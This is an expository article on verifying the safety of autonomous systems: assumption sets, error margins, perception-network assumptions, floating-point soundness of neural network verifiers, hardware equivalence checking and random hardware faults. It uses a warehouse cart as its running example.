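A design can have several minimal sets because it can meet its requirement in more than one way. In *Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores*, Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek give the example of a switch that turns a device on when either of two altimeters reads low. The requirement is only that the device turns on when both read low, so either altimeter is enough. Of the 475 models they tested, 394 had a single minimal set. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) points out that finding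 every set can be intractable because the number of combinations grows exponentially. However, testing one set can settle many others. If a set is sufficient, so is every larger set that contains it, and if it is insufficient, so is every subset. For the switch, six queries settled all 256 possible subsets of its eight equations.

In *Merit and Blame Assignment with Kind 2*, Larraz, Laurent and Tinelli used minimal sufficient sets of assumptions to find a flaw that an ordinary proof had not revealed. They modelled an aircraft that had to stay below a certain altitude. It had three altimeters and a voter that averaged the two closest readings, which was meant to let the aircraft tolerate one faulty altimeter. Their model checker, Kind 2, proved that the aircraft stayed below the limit. It then showed that every minimal sufficient set included the accuracy of all three altimeters, so the redundancy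 gave no protection.

The cause is that the voter averages the two closest readings. A working altimeter may be wrong by up to E, so if one working altimeter reads E too high and the other E too low, they are 2E apart. A faulty altimeter that reads almost 3E too low is then less than 2E from the low reading. The voter averages those two and is wrong by almost 2E, but the controller allowed for an error of only E. When Larraz and colleagues doubled the allowance, Kind 2 found three minimal sets, each containing a different pair of altimeters.

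Kind 2 can also list minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of premises whose joint failure breaks the proof. After the correction, every pair of altimeters was a cut set, and so was each of six other premises, including the controller's rule. A second range sensor would help the cart in the same way if the gate acted on the shorter of the two readings. A1 would then have to fail for both sensors at once to break the proof, but a failure of A2, A3, A4 or A5 alone would still break it.

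### How far each assumption can slip

A deleted premise leaves its quantity free to take any value. Real brakes lose a few per cent, so the engineer also needs to know the margin, the amount by which a quantity can be worse than assumed before the conclusion fails. The formula for the stop distance, D = vt + v²/(2a) + e, gives the cost of each change:

- **Delay.** D grows by v metres for each second, so an extra 0.1 s costs 0.2 m.
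- **Braking.** At 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, the braking distance rises from 1.0 to 1.33 m, which costs 0.33 m.
- **Speed.** D grows at a rate of t + v/a = 1.2 m for each extra m/s, so 0.1 m/s costs about 0.12 m.
- **Sensor error.** Each extra centimetre costs a centimetre.

A sensitivity calculated at the design point can dangerously underestimate the effect of a change, as the braking figure shows. At a = 2, the rate of change is −v²/(2a²), or −0.5 m per m/s², which predicts only 0.25 m of extra stopping distance. The true increase is larger because the distance grows faster as braking gets weaker.

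With its threshold at 1.5 m, the cart has no margin at all. If the designer raises the threshold to 1.7 m, the spare 0.2 m can absorb an extra delay of 0.1 s, or braking as weak as 1.67 m/s², but not both. With both faults the cart needs 1.8 m, has 1.6 m, and hits the obstacle at about 0.8 m/s. The two faults are tolerable together only if

2Δt + (2/a − 1) ≤ 0.2

where Δt is the extra delay in seconds. If the brake supplier and the network engineer each treat the 0.2 m as theirs, both can pass their own tests and the cart can still fail. The designer has to divide the margin between them, for example by allowing 0.05 s more delay and braking down to 1.82 m/s².

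Xu, Ganguli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to software timing in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. They criticise adding a buffer, such as 50% of processor capacity, without knowing where the safety boundary lies. They replace the requirement that a task never miss a deadline with conditions such as "at least m of any k consecutive deadlines are met", and calculate how far the machine can stray from its intended path under those conditions. Suppose each missed gate cycle adds 0.05 s to the cart's delay. With 0.2 m to spare, the cart can tolerate two misses in a row but not three, so a guarantee of meeting at least eight of any ten consecutive deadlines would be enough. They also note that a miss matters far more during a critical manoeuvre than in steady running.

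### The least a perception network must satisfy

When safety depends on a network, as in design two, engineers can calculate the least that the network must do for the whole system to be safe. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* by adapting a 2002 algorithm for ordinary software components. The result is called the weakest assumption, and the system is safe if and only if its perception satisfies this assumption.

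Their test case was an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a network with 24 layers, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided distances and angles into ranges and modelled the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states. With perfect perception, this model was safe. They then let the network's answers be anything at all and proceeded as follows:

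1. Add an error state, which the model enters if the aircraft breaks either limit.
2. Work backwards and mark every state from which the aircraft can reach the error whatever the network answers next.
3. Group the states that the same sequence of observations could lead to. If one state in a group is an error, treat the whole group as an error.
4. Remove the errors. The sequences that remain are the ones the network may produce.

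With three ranges for distance and three for angle, the assumption had 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of controller and aircraft. With 101 ranges for distance, the assumption had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model. The calculation did not require analysing the inside of the network, and it took 82 seconds on a laptop in the larger case.

The network can give many wrong answers without violating the assumption. If the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine possible answers are acceptable because each makes the controller turn left, although an ordinary accuracy test would count two of them as errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues reported that their industry partner was using such conditions to help write requirements for the network.

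A6 is also stricter than necessary, because the speed rule needs a report only while the cart still has room to slow down. In slowing from 2 to 0.5 m/s, the cart travels 0.4 m during the delay and 0.94 m while braking. To protect someone who steps out one metre ahead, the classifier therefore has to report that person by the time the cart is about 2.4 m away, and keep reporting, but a miss at ten metres is harmless. This weaker condition still has to hold for almost every encounter.

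Calculating the assumption does not show that the network satisfies it, and Păsăreanu and colleagues considered a formal proof infeasible. They proposed using the assumption as a monitor that aborts the run when the network's outputs leave the permitted sequences. However, the aircraft's true position is not available to the monitor, which can use only the network's estimates and therefore has to be stricter. In a probabilistic model based on 11,108 images, the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The monitor keeps the aircraft safe in the model, but it also interrupts journeys.

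Later work on the same aircraft system replaced the all-or-nothing condition with probabilities. Watson, Alur and colleagues observe in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) that a contract the network sometimes breaks gives no measure of how safe the system is. They measured TaxiNet's errors separately for each lighting condition. The network placed the heading in the correct range in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They used such figures to calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway over any sequence of bright and dark stretches. This adds the assumption that experts have listed all the relevant conditions and that the images represent each one fairly. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) accounts for possible failures of this assumption by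 giving a guarantee that weakens when the perception model is likely to be invalid in a new environment.

### EnergyShield's numbered list

Few papers make the deletion test as easy as Odema, Ferlez and colleagues (2023), in *EnergyShield*. Their system saves energy in a self-driving car by sending neural-network computations over a wireless link to nearby computers. A "shield" corrects unsafe steering commands, and a monitor calculates how long the car can safely wait for a reply. The safety theorem refers to five numbered assumptions:

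1. The obstacle is stationary, and the car must stay out of a disc around it.
2. The car moves as a simplified vehicle model predicts.
3. A perception network turns each sensor reading into the car's exact state relative to the obstacle.
4. The controller has the sensor reading at every time step.
5. The car's own hardware can run both networks within one time step.

In simulation, the unshielded car finished the track without a collision in 65.7% of runs, and in 22.9% when the researchers shifted the pedestrians' positions at random. With the shield, it finished every run in both settings. But the shield received the car's position and orientation directly from the simulator, so these runs provide no evidence for the third assumption, which is by far the hardest to satisfy. This gap is easy to see because the paper numbers its assumptions. However, the numbered list omits a cap on the car's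 speed, which the paper states elsewhere. The proof that the shield works relies on that cap too.

### Contradictory premises

Suppose one engineer writes the assumption that the brake grips within 0.10 s, and another adds, from a data sheet, that it takes at least 0.15 s. No brake satisfies both assumptions, so the solver finds no counterexample to any claim, including the claim that the cart can stop within a centimetre from any speed. A proof that succeeds only because no situation satisfies its premises is called vacuous.

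Such contradictions occur in published work. Ghassabani and colleagues' paper on finding all minimal sets cites a 2006 note by Pike about inconsistent axioms in a verification of fault-tolerant algorithms.

Searching for a minimal set can expose the problem. In the example, the proof still succeeds after the engineer deletes the gate's rule, the sensor bound and the speed limit, leaving only the two statements about the brake. A safety proof for the cart that does not need the gate is clearly wrong. A more direct check is to leave out the negated claim and have the solver look for any situation that satisfies all the premises.

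That situation should also resemble normal operation. If someone had typed v ≤ 0.2 instead of v ≤ 2, the premises would still be consistent but would describe a cart that barely moves. The engineer should therefore ask for a case in which the cart travels at 2 m/s and has to brake for an obstacle.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A solver can reveal a missing premise if the proof needs it. For instance, A1 to A5 omit the induction's starting condition. Given only those five, a model checker would return a counterexample in which the cart starts too close to a pallet to stop, and the engineer would notice the omission. Li and colleagues found that starting conditions often limit published safety guarantees and urge researchers to state that dependence.

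The solver gives no such warning about facts that the model takes for granted. The cart's model has separate symbols for the sensor error, the delay and the braking, as though each belonged to a separate piece of equipment. In the real cart, they may share parts:

- **A clock.** If one clock times both the gate's cycle and the brake controller's timeout, and it runs at half speed, each interval lasts 0.10 s instead of 0.05 s. The cart travels 0.2 m further, and neither device detects the error, because each measures time with the same slow clock.
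- **A power supply.** When the classifier's processor starts a heavy computation, the voltage may dip and reset the gate's chip. In design one, nothing that the classifier reports can affect the gate, but its power consumption can.
- **A sensor.** One depth camera might supply both the classifier's images and the gate's distances. A smear on the lens could then hide a worker from both.

Shared parts can also cancel the benefit of redundancy. If the cart's two range sensors run on the same power supply, a single voltage dip may disable both. This is a common-cause failure, and it can occur even when the minimal cut sets suggest that the cart can tolerate the loss of either sensor.

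Engineers look for such omissions by starting with the accident or the parts instead of the proof. A fault tree has the accident at the top, here "the cart hits an obstacle". Below it are the events that could cause it, joined by "or" if any one is enough and by "and" if all must happen together. One branch might be "both range sensors over-read", which joins the two sensors' errors with "and". The engineer continues down to physical events such as a loose connector or a failed voltage regulator. If the same regulator appears under both sensors, its failure alone can make both over-read.

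Hazard analysis covers a wider range of harms. A team goes through each function of the machine and asks what would happen if it were missing, late, wrong or active at the wrong time. For the cart, the team would find that braking at the wrong time can make the crate slide, a hazard that no analysis of the stop proof would have revealed.

Tools can automate part of this work. *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (2022) examines a method in which engineers add component faults to a design model, specify how each fault changes a component's output and spreads to other components, and recheck the safety properties with the faults present. The tool then lists the minimal cut sets and calculates the probabilities of combined faults. One fault can also affect receivers differently, as when a voltage dip resets the gate but leaves the motor controller running.

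The tool can inject only the faults that engineers have modelled, so someone still has to compare the model with the wiring diagram and the parts list. For the cart, that comparison would add at least three premises: the clock keeps time within a stated tolerance, the gate's power supply stays within its limits however much power the classifier's processor draws, and the range sensor shares no optics with the camera.

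## Whether the chip computes the function that was verified

A2, the assumption that the gate computes the stop rule, can fail even on a chip with no bit flips and no ageing. It can fail through the arithmetic, because the induction allows a distance to take any real value, while a chip stores every number in a fixed number of bits. It can also fail in translation, because engineers usually describe a circuit in a programming language and rely on a chain of tools to turn the description into logic gates.

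### Arithmetic in the gate

The cart's gate is a very simple safety circuit. If the range sensor reports whole millimetres, the stop rule is the comparison r > 1500, which requires no rounding. A 12-bit reading has only 4,096 possible values, so a technician can test them all.

The simple gate stops a slow cart far too early, so a designer might have the gate calculate the stop distance from the measured speed, as vt + v²/(2a) + e. This makes the circuit much easier to get wrong. In millimetres and seconds, v is 2,000 at full speed and v² is 4,000,000, but a 16-bit register holds at most 65,535. If the circuit keeps only the lowest 16 bits, v² becomes 2,304. The circuit then calculates a braking distance of 0.6 mm instead of 1,000 mm, and the gate permits motion until the reading falls to about 0.5 m. With the worst sensor error, the obstacle is 0.4 m away at that point, and the cart reaches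 it at almost 2 m/s, just as the brake begins to grip.

Slow test runs would not reveal the mistake, because the square still fits the register at speeds up to 0.255 m/s. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that errors of the same general kind, faulty conversions between number types, destroyed a rocket worth $370 million.

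Overflow produces very large errors, which a good test can catch. Rounding errors are tiny and occur at almost every step, so they are harder to rule out, especially in a neural network that adds up millions of products.

### Why the order of additions matters

Most networks calculate in floating point, a format that stores a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The common 64-bit version keeps 53 digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but just above that only every second one, so the computer has to round the rest. Consider two sums, each worked from left to right:

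2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0

2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both sums equal 1. In the upper sum, the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53, so the subtraction gives 0. In the lower sum, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1, so the result is 1.

Every neuron in a network computes a sum like this, of its inputs multiplied by their weights. The order of the additions depends on the software library and the processor, not on the trained model, and it can change from one run to the next. *TAO* (2025) attributes such variation to the reordering of sums, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling. Engineers can use tools such as FPRev to find out which order a given system uses, but a verifier cannot try every order. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a neuron may have hundreds of inputs.

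### Theoretical and practical soundness

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network has some property for a range of inputs, for instance that no small change to a certain image alters its assigned class. A verifier is sound if it never "proves" something false. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds on the output the network would have in exact arithmetic. A practically sound verifier gives correct bounds on the output the deployed network produces, including the effects of rounding and any variation in the order of operations.

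The two sums above show that these guarantees differ. Many verifiers use interval analysis, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up so that the exact value always stays between them. Suppose a verifier computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1. Its interval is [0, 0] after the subtraction and [1, 1] after the addition. This result is theoretically sound because the exact answer is 1. If the safety requirement is an output of at least 0.5, the verifier reports success, but a device that adds in the other order outputs 0 and violates the requirement.

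If the verifier had followed the device's order, its interval would have been [2^53, 2^53 + 2] after the addition and [0, 2] at the end. That interval contains both answers, so the verifier would not have approved the network. Careful rounding inside the verifier therefore doesn't help if the verifier assumes the wrong order.

Szász and colleagues proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants, the methods verifiers currently use to achieve provable theoretical soundness. They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks they designed to react to the order or precision of operations in deployment, and all of the verifiers were vulnerable. They conclude that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of can guarantee the safety of a deployed network, and argue that practical soundness requires far more computation. Engineers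 could instead fix the order of operations and make the verifier follow it, but *TAO* notes that libraries with reproducible results run more slowly and take considerable engineering work.

Researchers had known for some years about part of the problem, which is that floating-point rounding can invalidate a verifier's result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used MIPVerify, a verifier that is meant to either prove a property or produce a counterexample. For some images, MIPVerify reported that no small change could alter the class, but Jia and Rinard found small changes that did. They had to search separately for each of several standard implementations of the same network because each rounded differently.

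Such failures need not be common in an ordinary network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that compares the network's highest score with each of the others. It certifies an image if the lead m over every other class satisfies

m > Lε

where ε is the largest change to the image under consideration and L limits how much the lead can shrink per unit of change. The certifier does this calculation exactly, and its developers had formally verified it. Murray nevertheless found certified images with near-identical neighbours that the running network classified differently. The differences were minuscule, between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. The usual values of ε for the three networks are 0.14 to 0.3, and at those values the search found no false certificate for any test image.

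The result changed when Murray altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. The altered network still recognised 98.33% of handwritten digits, compared with 98.40% for the original. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. A certifier that uses exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered network from the original.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead by adding to Lε a proved bound on the effect of rounding for every image within ε. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates that the search had found and still took only milliseconds per image. The stricter requirement removed few certificates except on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

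None of this affects design one, whose proof holds whatever the network outputs. In design two, the evidence for A6 is likely to be a measured miss rate, and rounding will probably add little to the number of people the classifier already misses. Testers can include the effect of rounding in that measurement with little extra work by running the compiled network on the cart's own processor instead of the version that came out of training. Rounding becomes a serious concern when safety depends on a proof about the network, or when an outsider supplied the weights.

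### Rounding as an opponent in a game

A proof can also allow for errors from the start. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) begin with a control rule that lists the permitted commands in each state and has already been proved safe for unlimited time in exact arithmetic. They set a limit on the total error, prove that the machine is safe despite any error within that limit, and then build a circuit that stays within it. The same limit can cover rounding, imprecise sensors and imprecise actuators.

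Their introductory example is a robot that drives towards a wall. Let p be its distance from the wall, v the velocity it chooses for the next control cycle, and T the longest time a cycle can last. The robot can only move forwards, and the rule is

v ≥ 0 and Tv ≤ p

In exact arithmetic this is safe, since the robot never covers more than the remaining distance in one cycle. Suppose the real velocity is v + ε, where the error ε lies between −δ and δ. At the wall, p is 0 and the rule permits only v = 0, but a positive error still pushes the robot into the wall.

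Stopping earlier only delays the collision. If the error is 1 cm/s and each cycle lasts one second, a robot that "stops" 10 cm from the wall moves forward 1 cm per cycle and reaches the wall after ten cycles. The rule fails for every error δ above zero, because the robot has no command that makes up for lost distance.

The rule works again if the robot can reverse, with v anywhere between −V and V. At the wall the robot chooses v = −δ, so its real velocity is between −2δ and 0 and it cannot move forwards. The proof requires δ ≤ V/2, which keeps the fastest reverse speed, 2δ, within the limit V. If there is a second wall behind the robot, the gap W between the walls must also be at least 2δT, because the robot's position after one cycle is uncertain by that much.

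The cart avoids this problem because its safe state is a brake that holds it still. If its safe state were a zero-speed motor command, it could creep towards an obstacle as the robot does.

Teuber and colleagues express the general problem as a game between two players. Demon chooses the commands and tries to keep the machine safe, while Angel chooses the errors and the behaviour of the surroundings and tries to cause a crash. (The names come from an existing logic for games, hence the "good" demon and "bad" angel of the title.) A control rule is robust if Demon can always win. To establish this, they check a condition with the following form:

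- for every state that the safety proof allows, and every error in the sensor reading,
- there is a permitted command such that,
- for every error in carrying it out, the resulting command is still one that the rule permits in the true state.

A solver can decide this condition because it involves only arithmetic on real numbers. A network returns one command for each reading, so the check for a network replaces "there is a permitted command" with "the network's command". Existing verifiers for exact arithmetic can perform this check. If the rule itself is not robust, every network will fail. By testing the rule separately, engineers can avoid retraining a network when they should be changing the rule. The rule test is conservative, so a rule that fails it may still be robust.

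For the robot, Teuber and colleagues used a short formula in place of a network:

v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10)

They allowed errors of 0.25 in both the distance reading and the velocity, with cycles of length 1. At the wall, the sensor may report a distance of 0.25 instead of 0. The formula then gives v = 9.5 − 100/10.25, or about −0.256. Even if the velocity error adds 0.25, the robot still backs away at about 0.006. With 10 in place of 9.5, the formula is safe in exact arithmetic, but it gives a velocity of zero at the wall, so any forward error causes a collision.

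They then used Daisy, a tool that calculates worst-case rounding errors, to choose the number of bits for the circuit's fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. With 32 bits throughout, the rounding error was at most 5.37 × 10^-6 and the calculation took 68 clock cycles. The proof allowed far more error, so Daisy could reduce every number to 17 bits or fewer, and the calculation then took 30 cycles. In a real robot, the motor's inaccuracy would also have to fit within the 0.25, so the designer would need to divide that allowance between the motor and the circuit, just as the cart's designer divides the spare 0.2 m between delay and braking.

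### Cruise control and aircraft networks

The researchers applied the method to four networks, two for adaptive cruise control and two for aircraft collision avoidance. The published cruise-control rule had the same weakness as the robot's. It permitted any acceleration from −B, the hardest braking, up to a maximum A, as long as braking at −B would still avoid a crash. In the most critical states, the car is safe only if it brakes at exactly −B, so the slightest shortfall breaks the guarantee. Teuber and colleagues had to revise the rule before they could prove it robust. The cart's proof assumes only that the brake achieves at least 2 m/s², and the designer can set that figure below what the brake delivers in tests, so the proof does not depend on the brake achieving an exact value.

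One cruise-control network outputs an acceleration, and its proof holds for errors of up to 1.0 in that command. The other chooses whether to brake, keep a constant relative speed or accelerate, and its proof holds only for errors of up to 0.01. The aircraft networks issue new advice when the current advice is "do not climb" or "do not descend".

| | Cruise control, any acceleration | Cruise control, three commands | Aircraft, "do not climb" | Aircraft, "do not descend" |
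|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 256 | 256 | 270 | 270 |
| Proof in exact arithmetic | 2.02 min | 59 s | 18.92 min | 15.75 min |
| Proof with errors | 9.3 min | 1 min | 27.45 min | 19.1 min |
| Bits per number | 31–32 | 29–32 | 42 before tuning | 42 before tuning |
| Time to generate the code | 1.53 h | 2.01 h | 1.73 h | 1.82 h |
| Clock cycles per answer | 567 | 579 | 655 | 656 |

Allowing for errors slowed the proofs, by a factor of more than four in one case, but all four proofs finished within half an hour. The resulting circuits are fast enough for the cart. On an FPGA running at 100 MHz, 656 cycles take less than 7 microseconds, and the cart's gate has 50,000 microseconds for sampling and computation. The cycle counts come from the design software, not from measurements on a running chip. Varying the number of bits within a network saved 2% to 6% of the bits here, less than for the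 robot.

Three of these networks are classifiers, which are particularly vulnerable to rounding. In a network that outputs an acceleration, a small error changes the acceleration slightly, and a proof with some tolerance can still hold. But a classifier chooses the class with the highest score. If the exact scores are 4.01 for "brake" and 4.00 for "accelerate", an error of 0.01 in each can swap them, and the car accelerates instead of braking.

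More precise arithmetic makes such swaps rarer but cannot eliminate them, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two classes. The proof therefore has to show that the car is safe with either command wherever the two might swap. A cruise-control network can meet this condition if it starts braking early enough that coasting for one more cycle is still safe.

It would be much harder to show this for the cart's classifier. A swap between "person" and "no person" is harmless while the person is more than about 2.4 m away, but a worker half hidden by a rack may produce a borderline score at any distance. The networks in the table also take only a few numbers as input, such as relative position and speed, and the larger cruise-control design has about 12,000 parameters. A classifier for camera images is usually far bigger.

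### Verifying the code as it will run

Engineers who can obtain the network's source code might try to verify it directly. General-purpose software verifiers model floating-point rounding and the order of operations exactly as the code specifies them. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks. They knew in advance whether each program had the property being checked, and roughly half did not.

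One test concerns SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to the output of each neuron. It is defined as x/(|x| + 1), and in exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating point, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would be wrong for the deployed code.

The tools had 15 minutes for each program. On average they gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC solved the most, with 371 correct answers, but it also gave 121 wrong ones. All of those were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but do not put anyone in danger. PeSCo declared a faulty program safe ten times, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

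Success depended heavily on size. The average tool solved 42% of the tests on single layers, but only 3% of those on networks trained for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft, and none of those on another set of networks of similar size. The 2026 version of ESBMC gave no wrong answers, compared with ten from the 2025 version, but the number of programs it solved fell from 231 to 114. These tools are therefore a poor basis for trusting a camera classifier. A gate that needs only a few lines of integer arithmetic is far easier to check, and a tool that models 16-bit registers should quickly find the overflow in the speed-dependent gate.

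Integer arithmetic also removes the problem of ordering, since a sum of integers is the same in any order as long as nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard suggested quantised networks, which represent numbers with few bits, to avoid floating-point errors. But quantising changes the network, so a proof about the original applies to the quantised version only if it accounts for the difference, as Teuber and colleagues' method does.

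A direct proof about the quantised network need not be harder in principle. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that for linear requirements, such as one score exceeding another, the problem stays in NP, the same complexity class as verification in exact arithmetic. Requirements on the individual bits of a number can move the problem to PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is harder. These results describe how the worst case grows with network size, so they do not guarantee that a tool will be fast enough for a particular classifier.

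### From the verified design to the circuit

Even if the design is correct, including its rounding, tools still have to turn it into a working circuit. For an FPGA, they usually produce a register-transfer description, which specifies what each storage element holds after each clock tick. They convert this into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them, and then into a bitstream, the file that configures the chip. A bug in any of these tools could change the function the chip computes, and so could a person with access to them.

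In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) deliberately altered a network while a compiler was turning it into a circuit, and neither the trained model nor the compiler's simulation showed the change. *HAMLOCK* (2025) reports that an attacker who splits the tampering between the model and the hardware can evade checks that examine only one of them.

The standard defence against both accidents and tampering is equivalence checking, which compares two versions of a design for every possible input. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), hardware engineers use it routinely to compare register-transfer descriptions with each other and with the resulting gates, and to check late changes to a design. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EquivFusion*, extend it to comparisons between a network operation in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library,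 and the finished netlist. The check has four steps:

1. Translate both versions into the same formal notation.
2. Connect them to the same inputs.
3. Add logic that outputs 1 if their results differ in any bit. The combined circuit is known as a miter.
4. Use a solver to search for an input that makes the miter output 1.

If no such input exists, the two versions are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns an input on which they differ, which helps the engineer find the bug. The versions need not resemble each other internally. In one test, Zhu and colleagues proved that a sorting circuit gave the same results as a C++ program, although the two used different sorting methods.

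Another test compared PyTorch's dot product, the basic multiply-and-add operation in a neural network, with a netlist of logic gates. The two were equivalent with 8-bit outputs, but the solver found a mismatch when the researchers widened the outputs to 32 bits. The hardware extended negative intermediate values to the greater width differently from PyTorch. This did not affect the lowest eight bits, so the 8-bit comparison had not exposed the difference. An engineer therefore has to run the check at the width the product will use and repeat it after changing the width.

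For the cart, the engineer would compare the gate's netlist with the stop-distance formula, computed in numbers wide enough never to overflow. The solver would reveal the 16-bit mistake by returning a speed above 0.255 m/s at which the two disagree. It would not detect a mistake in the formula itself, such as leaving out the sensor error, because the netlist would contain the same omission. The safety proof has to rule out that kind of mistake.

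Circuits with memory are harder to compare. EquivFusion copies the circuit once for each clock cycle and checks a chosen number of cycles, so it cannot detect a change that takes effect only after those cycles. Zhu and colleagues designed it for arithmetic and recommend model checking for circuits whose behaviour depends on complicated sequences of events. The cart's gate has very little memory, perhaps a timer and the last reading, so a model checker should be able to cover every state the gate can reach.

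Equivalence checking also needs a trustworthy version to compare against, which a buyer of someone else's design may not have. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) describes a method that works without one for accelerators in which, by design, earlier inputs do not affect later results. Any such effect is therefore a sign of tampering, and the method can prove that there is none, however long the trigger sequence. It examines the register-transfer description, so the buyer still needs an equivalence check to cover the steps from there to the chip.

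A buyer can also leave most of the computation to the supplier. In *Proof-Carrying Hardware*, Drzevitzky proposed that the supplier of a circuit deliver the bitstream with a formal proof that the circuit satisfies the buyer's safety policy. Finding a proof may take a lot of computation, but checking it takes comparatively little, because the checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The buyer checks the proof against their own copy of the policy, so a circuit altered to violate that policy should fail the check. The idea adapts proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee introduced for software in 1996.

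Drzevitzky demonstrated the method on circuits that control access to memory. The experiments confirmed that it moved most of the work from the buyer to the supplier. However, they used an abstract FPGA with its own bitstream format, and the proofs for circuits that store state covered only a limited number of clock cycles.

The cart's stop rule, which forbids motion at a reading of 1,500 mm or less, would make a good safety policy because it is so short. A factory that received a proof of this rule with every update to the gate would no longer have to trust the supplier's compiler or staff. It would still have to trust the proof checker and the description of how the bitstream configures the real chip. If the chip's manufacturer doesn't publish that description, the factory can verify the netlist but has to rely on the manufacturer's tools to turn it into a bitstream.

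## Random hardware faults

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. It was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the accident record on NTSB Reports (2025), and the crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French air accident bureau, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds. The pitch-down probably happened during a switchover involving the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll.

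AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes Airbus's notice to operators and the airline's fault report, which identifies the second ELAC as the cause. Airbus had found that one hardware version, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus (2025) publicly warned that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

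European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the next flight, which grounded about 6,000 aircraft. The main remedy was reverting to the previous software, L103+. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports that ELAC B computers with earlier software were not vulnerable, and that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

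Nobody has established the cause. The US accident record describes the ELAC's software design only as a possible contributing factor, and the investigation was still open in May 2026. Later that year, Airways Magazine's *How Solar Storms and Cosmic Radiation Impact Aircraft Maintenance Operations* repeated Airbus's explanation without new findings. A particle that flips a bit leaves the silicon undamaged, so examining the computer may never confirm what happened.

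Daniels (2026), a safety engineer who helped write the aviation software standard DO-178C, offers an explanation in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* He says he suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software did too little to protect the function's data.

If Airbus is right, the aircraft could tolerate a corrupted value under L103+ but not under L104, whatever the exact mechanism. In terms of the deletion test, engineers could have removed the assumption "the data in this computer stay intact" from the safety argument for L103+, but the software update to L104 made that assumption necessary, even though the hardware was the same.

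An update to the cart's gate could have the same effect. Suppose the first version has the 1,500 mm threshold wired into its logic, and a later version stores it in a register so technicians can adjust it. Engineers prove again that the gate compares the two numbers correctly. But 1,500 in binary is 10111011100, and if the leading 1 flips to 0, the threshold drops to 476 mm. With the worst sensor error, the obstacle is then 0.376 m away when the gate first refuses, and the cart hits it at 2 m/s before the brake grips.

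### Transient flips, permanent defects and silent corruption

The rounding and toolchain errors discussed earlier are in the design, so every copy of the chip has them. Random faults occur in individual chips at unpredictable times.

A transient fault, or soft error, changes stored data without damaging the chip. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) lists cosmic neutrons, alpha particles from radioactive isotopes and electromagnetic leakage among the causes. The error lasts until something overwrites the bit. An intermediate result may be overwritten within microseconds, but a processor typically loads a network's weights only once, so a flipped weight can affect every image for hours.

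A permanent defect, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, survives a restart. On many FPGAs, a transient flip can have a similar effect because the chip stores the layout of its circuit in memory. Airways Magazine cites 2022 research showing that a flip in this memory persists until the system rewrites the bit. In the cart, such a flip could turn the verified comparison into a different one. Rewriting the memory every ten seconds would repair the circuit, but the cart can travel 20 m between rewrites.

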